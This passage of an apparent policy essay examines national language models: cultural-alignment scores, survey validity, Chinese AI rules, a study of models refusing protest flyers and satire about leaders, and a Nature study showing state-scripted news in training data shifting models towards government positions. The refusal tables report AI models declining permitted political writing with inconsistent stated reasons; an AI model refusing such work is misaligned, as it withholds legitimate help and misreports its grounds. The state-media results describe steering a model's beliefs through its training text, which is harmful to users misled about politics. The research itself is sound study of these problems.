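| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B (AI Sweden) | 61.4% | 95.1% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (SCBX) | 45.8% | 72.7% |

Only Qwen won, and its win seems to reflect familiarity with the test more than knowledge of China, though it could reflect both. The Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public test on which Alibaba benchmarks its own models, and a Qwen model a tenth of the size got the same score.

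The Thai and Nordic models lost to GPT-4o, but they have only 8 billion parameters, so a fairer comparison is with Llama 3, the model their developers adapted. Llama scored 47.1% on the Thai questions and 62.4% on the Norwegian ones, about a point higher than the adapted model in each case. Agarwal and colleagues found the same in India, where Sarvam-M answered 79% of the questions on Indian customs correctly and its Mistral base 81%. On Indian etiquette, the adaptation lowered accuracy from 61% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. One question was about a guest who passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Sarvam-M rated this acceptable, while the base model rated it unacceptable.

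Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the Indian training text itself made the models worse at this. Several of the Indic developers had machine-translated English examples into Hindi, which teaches a model to discuss American subjects in Hindi. Catastrophic forgetting may also contribute.

HyperClovaX is the strongest case for a national model here. It scored below GPT-4o on the Korean exam but beat the widely used Mistral-123B and Qwen2-72B by about 15 points. When Chae and colleagues had models continue a passage from a Korean novel, native speakers rated HyperClovaX 4.7 out of 5 for cultural fit and GPT-4o 4.3. On everyday questions, they rated HyperClovaX 4.3 and GPT-4o 4.8. There were only 15 raters across all six languages, so these differences could easily be due to chance. But the exam result supports the language argument for national models, because a committed domestic developer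 did better than big foreign developers that had focused less on Korean.

### Do the surveys measure anything?

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) argues that researchers read too much into models' places on the values map. Nguyen and Ahmad gave the map's ten questions to twelve models, in English, and varied the prompt in 30 ways that should not matter, such as using a friendly or a combative tone. They computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question, where noise is the variation between repeated runs plus the variation between prompts, and signal is how much the models differ from one another.

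In 49 of 117 cases, or 42%, the noise was larger than the signal. A change of tone alone could shift a model by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. Rewording the prompt around the question on homosexuality changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer in 25 of 29 versions. Some models could not be placed on the map at all. Llama 3.1 did not answer the questions on homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, did not answer the one on national pride. These questions best separate one culture from another, and developers train models to be cautious about them.

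Even so, all ten models that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half, where Western countries cluster. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute this shared lean more to the instrument, which reduces ten English questions to two dimensions, than to the training text.

There is reason to doubt that last step. Their signal is the spread between models, so the ratio rises when models resemble one another. A high ratio means that nobody can reliably say which of two models is nearer to India, but the lean they share could still be real. Haslett and colleagues also found the lean using different questions, which they asked in Chinese as well, and Agarwal and colleagues found it using 94 questions from another survey. The Western lean therefore looks real, but a model's exact position and small differences between a national model and its base don't deserve much weight.

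A deeper difficulty is that surveys are a weak guide to what people do. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in standard value questionnaires, then to rank the values that mattered in a series of concrete situations. A person's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method may explain part of this result, since the team used a language model to translate people's stated values into the questionnaire's categories. But people's priorities also changed with the subject. They ranked conformity above self-direction in questions of law and rights, and well below it in choices about their own lives. A model could therefore match a country's survey answers perfectly and still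 give poor advice about a specific situation, such as a quarrel over an inheritance.

### Telling the model where it is

If a model's values don't match local ones, the easiest remedy is to change the prompt. A researcher or a ministry can tell the model that it is an average person in India, or ask the question in Hindi.

Stating an Indian identity or using Hindi did almost nothing for the Indic models on the opinion questions. Agarwal and colleagues found that the stated identity changed the average nCAD by 0.02 and Hindi changed it by 0.06. In the Chinese study, a matching language and a matching nationality each raised similarity on the World Values Survey items by about 0.04, which is too little to close a gap of 0.30. Yao and colleagues also found that cultural instructions brought models closer to real people's values, but a handful of randomly chosen community members remained a much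 better guide.

Instructions do change a model's output, at least superficially. Agarwal and colleagues had 115 Indians write short essays, most of them with a model suggesting how to continue. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It suggested pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, and a barbecue for an essay about India's Independence Day. When it was told that the user was Indian, every first suggestion was Indian, but the prose read like a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

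*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared Poland's Bielik, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 3 with survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States, using Slovakia as a stand-in for Poland. Each model was asked a single question, "How important is God in your life?", and answered on a scale from 1 to 10 as 63 kinds of person, defined by country, sex, age and education. No model fitted its home country best. Qwen fitted Chinese respondents worst, with a misfit of 0.436, roughly equivalent to every answer being four points off. Bielik tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale. When asked to answer as a middle-aged American man with a medium level of education, it answered 5 about 90% of the time, although 37% of such men answer 10.

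The researchers then trained Bielik on other survey answers from the five groups it fitted worst. The training used fewer than 1,200 examples, took under 15 minutes on one chip, and cut the misfit by 16.8%. But the worst-fitted groups had been American before the training, and afterwards they were all elderly Chinese. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training shifted the bias rather than removing it. That may not matter much for a national model, since a Polish ministry can accept one that misjudges elderly Chinese people. It would matter if training shifted the bias from one group of Poles to another, but one question about God isn't enough to show whether it does.

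Hiring local raters for post-training may also do less to instill local values than it seems. Yao and colleagues looked at the comments people gave to explain why they preferred one answer to another in conversations about values and controversial subjects. People mentioned agreeing with the answer's values in only 11.4% of the comments, while they mentioned helpfulness in 55.7%. A developer who wants to learn local values from raters probably has to ask them about values directly.

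### Whose values?

All of these scores are based on the assumption that a country has one set of values. Yao and colleagues tested it with their questionnaires and found that demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between cultures. By that measure, knowing whether someone is Korean or Japanese is only slightly more informative about their values than knowing their age, sex or region.

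This makes "local values" harder to match than the phrase suggests. A model that gave every Singaporean the national average answer would be wrong about many of them. When the models that Yao and colleagues tested imitated a community, their answers were closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller ones such as Eurasians. The answers were also usually closer to what people thought their community expected than to what they believed themselves. A developer who uses a model to generate "local" training examples, which is much cheaper than asking people, is therefore likely to get socially expected views rather than the ones people hold.

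### The models that matter most

The Indian models in these tests are mostly small adaptations. Sarvam, Gnani.ai and BharatGen unveiled newer models in New Delhi in 2026, and *India's Sovereign AI Surge* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), credits them with multilingual fluency and reduced bias. Agarwal and colleagues tested Sarvam-M but none of these newer models. Sarvam 105B and BharatGen's Param2 would be especially worth testing because their developers trained them from scratch, so a French or American base model could not explain the results.

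The Gulf is even less well covered. The only model for Arabic speakers in Nguyen and Ahmad's study was AceGPT, which refused too often to get a score. They did not test Falcon, Jais, ALLaM, K2 Think or humain-m3. AI Singapore built SEA-LION 4.5 on a Qwen model, and the nearest evidence for it in these studies comes from older Qwen models, which answered like Americans.

The cost of testing these models does not justify leaving them out. Asking a model the 19 World Values Survey questions 20 times takes 380 short queries, which cost a trivial amount compared with training even the cheapest of these models.

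## How governments shape what models say

A government that pays for a national model usually also decides which values count as local. It can replace its people's views with its own positions and present those positions as the national culture.

This substitution is hard to prove, especially in the countries where it is most likely. A model's refusal to mock the King of Thailand may reflect Thai opinion, Thai law or both. Only a survey could tell them apart, and people who could go to prison for insulting a ruler may not tell a pollster what they think of him.

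Governments can influence a model's answers through the law, the press that supplies its training text, post-training, and filters on its output.

### What Chinese law requires

China openly regulates what models say. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Services that can sway public opinion must also go through a security assessment and register their algorithms. Most people anywhere would agree with most of the twelve official core values, which include democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism, but the Communist Party decides what those words mean.

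A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 turned the principle into a test. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample. The developer also writes at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A developer therefore can't comply by making the model refuse everything political, and a separate check covers whether the model's answers are acceptable.

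These rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They don't apply to a copy of a DeepSeek model running on an American company's servers, although DeepSeek may have trained the model with the rules in mind.

### Who refuses to criticize whom

Researchers tested such copies for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. They asked ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places actively punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address and repeated each request five times.

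The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The rates for eight of the models were:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
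| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

(A separate table in the Board's report, on Taiwan, gives different figures for several of these models. Its labels seem to be wrong: the numbers match the ones above if Google's and DeepSeek's rows change places, and OpenAI's two rows do the same.)

The DeepSeek models don't stand out, which suggests that Chinese law doesn't explain the gap. They could still be much stricter than the other models about China alone, because the average for restrictive countries covers five of them. But Llama 4 Maverick, an American model, refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and none of the five requests for a flyer against Donald Trump.

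The Board couldn't determine the cause. The training text may contain the restrictions, or developers may have trained the models to avoid putting people at risk. The models' own explanations aren't reliable evidence of the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer about the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, once on the grounds that it couldn't critique "any other specific political leader", but it wrote all five flyers about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, which doesn't apply to someone in Australia.

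Foreign developers thereby help any government that wants protection from criticism, without any effort on its part. This also complicates the case against national models, because a Thai democracy supporter who wants a flyer may not get one from Google's model either.

None of the ten models was Emirati or Saudi, so the results show how foreign models treat the Saudi government and can't be applied to ALLaM or Falcon. The Board's full set of prompts takes 1,400 requests per model, which would be cheap to run on either. A good test of Gulf models would add questions about religion and about the rights of women and migrant workers, because the Board asked only about rulers and governments.

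### State media as training text

A government that tightly controls the press can affect models it has no legal power over, because text from its newspapers ends up in their training data. The main evidence is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in Nature.

The researchers started with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts, and about 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They looked for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for pretraining. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political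 institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training text secret, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorized. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. The material was therefore probably in the models' training text.

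To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the model retrained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

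This result is causal because the researchers changed only the training text. Copies trained on other state-controlled news about the same topics, or on random Chinese web pages, also became more favourable, but less so. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and the scripting adds to it. Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, which probably made it easier to shift, though the team also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

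The procedure should worry builders of national models, because the ALLaM and SEA-LION teams have used the same one on Llama models. If a country's data codifies its culture, as Huang said, then where the government controls the press, the data also codifies the government's messaging. A team that collected national newspapers in good faith and without instructions could end up with a pro-government model.

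The effect seems to reach American commercial models as well. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine annotators judge which answer in each pair was more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the questions weren't about China. When another language model was the judge, it chose that answer 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so the effect was, if anything, stronger in the larger models.

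The researchers chose the language of the question, so the language caused the difference in the answers. The Llama experiment supports the inference that state media are behind this difference, but people who write in Chinese may also be kinder to China for reasons unrelated to state media.

The last study is purely correlational. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so the local press probably supplies much of the text in that language. Where the media were less free, models gave more favourable answers about the country in its own language than in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction. Countries with less free media also differ in many other ways, any of which might contribute. No Arab country is among the 37, because none is home to 70% of Arabic speakers, so the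 study can't establish anything about the Gulf.

These results don't contradict the survey evidence that Chinese models answer moral questions as Americans do. A model can give American answers about divorce and the government's answers about the Party, and its answers on both subjects would then not reflect what Chinese people think.

### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

A government can also have a foreign company do the post-training. In February 2026 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with the Emirati group G42 on a version of ChatGPT that would be tuned to the UAE's local dialect, political outlook and limits on speech (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's own use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would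 project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

This comes from one anonymous source describing a hope, and the details were still under discussion. But the discussion was not about what Emiratis tell pollsters. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and national security adviser, so it is hard to distinguish the customer from the monarchy.

Albergotti reports that OpenAI adjusts its models for a country in post-training, an ordinary method, because retraining them would cost too much. For a government with the right supplier, this is much easier than building a model like Falcon, and would produce a much stronger one.

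It isn't clear what became of the project. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, but the state news agency's account, carried in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, doesn't mention a tuned ChatGPT. The government agreement covers a system that helps officials check permit applications against regulations, starting with food imports, which doesn't require a model to follow a political line. The models run in data centres inside the UAE. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) quotes an Abu Dhabi official as saying the partnership began early in the year, around the time of the Semafor report, but that doesn't show it is the same project.

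Under another, more relevant agreement, G42's subsidiary Inception42 will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Unlike civil servants, schoolchildren may not recognize their government's position when a chatbot presents it as fact.

### Would OpenAI's own rules forbid it?

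OpenAI published its limits on such adaptations in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day as the Semafor story. Under the limits that apply to every use of its models, customers may not use them for persecution or mass surveillance, for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or to erode participation in civic processes. For consumer products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises that localization will not change the substance or balance of the facts, though it may change the language or tone. If the law forces an omission, OpenAI promises to tell the user in the answer what type of information is missing and why.

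OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, leaves room for a chatbot that reflects a monarchy's politics. Its stricter promises cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models, and organizations that buy ChatGPT accounts, to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. Developers can override the default of objectivity. In one of the document's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. The rule on localization also has an exception for legal compliance, even in consumer products.

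OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven weeks after the Semafor report, kept this division. Explicit instructions can still override objectivity, but OpenAI commits to never using hidden instructions to compromise it in ChatGPT and its other first-party products.

A version that the Emirati government orders for its own staff would most likely fall on the looser side. The ban on manipulation could still apply, depending on how the model is used. Drafting press releases in the government's voice is ordinary press office work. Telling an official, without any notice, that critics of the country's human rights record are simply mistaken is closer to manipulation. If the same model were used in every classroom, "scaled" would be a fair description. OpenAI would have to make this judgment about a customer with money in the company, since MGX, an investment firm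 backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

The published limits should stop OpenAI from quietly giving ordinary ChatGPT users in Dubai the monarchy's official position, but they probably wouldn't stop the version that Semafor described.

### Filters on answers

Filters are cruder than post-training, which is an advantage for the user. If a filter blocks an answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. When post-training slants an answer, it looks like any other, and the user would have to ask the same question elsewhere to notice.

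OpenAI planned to keep the global ChatGPT available in the UAE and to tell users when local law restricts an answer. In Albergotti's example, someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request breaks the law. This is still censorship, although the user is told about it.

Filters are separate from the model, so someone who downloads the model's weights doesn't get the filters. The Oversight Board's team switched off its cloud providers' optional safety filters, so the refusals in its results most likely came from the models themselves. People who use the same models through an app may see more refusals.

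### Replies to the criticism

American firms also choose values for their users. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered its chatbot Grok towards a specific political topic, and that Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicized historically inaccurate ones. OpenAI's rule that its models should stay neutral on moral controversies is also a choice of values, and the company admits the rule may be controversial.

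The argument that American models are also slanted is a good answer to anyone who thinks foreign models are neutral, but it does much less to justify a government's own line. Someone who dislikes Grok can use another chatbot, and xAI can't imprison its critics. In China, users have to choose among services that have all passed the same government test. Even if American models are just as slanted, that wouldn't make a government's position the same as its people's values.

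Another reply is that elected governments, including those of France and India, also run these programmes. A state bank's stake in Mistral doesn't make the company an arm of the state. Voters can remove a government that meddles, and journalists can report the meddling. But the Nature study suggests that press freedom matters more here than elections, because the pattern it found followed media freedom. India holds elections but ranks low internationally for press freedom. Elections also don't establish what people think about alcohol or divorce. If an elected government prefers to overrule its public, as it might on military rule, it should say so and not describe the result as local values.

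Open weights are the most useful response to government influence over models. Anyone can test a published model without the developer's permission, on servers that the developer's government doesn't control, as the Oversight Board's team did with DeepSeek's. Opponents of a government can also retrain a model and share it, which Albergotti expects will make AI harder to control than social media was.

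But most people will use the official app and never see the weights, and retraining works just as well in the other direction. A ministry can take an open American model and give it the government's views for very little money. Published weights also don't show what text the model was trained on. Waight and colleagues could count the state media in CulturaX because the collection is public, but for the commercial models they had to guess from how the models completed half-finished sentences. A government that wants people to believe its model isn't a mouthpiece should publish the weights, the training text and the instructions it gave to the people who rated the answers.
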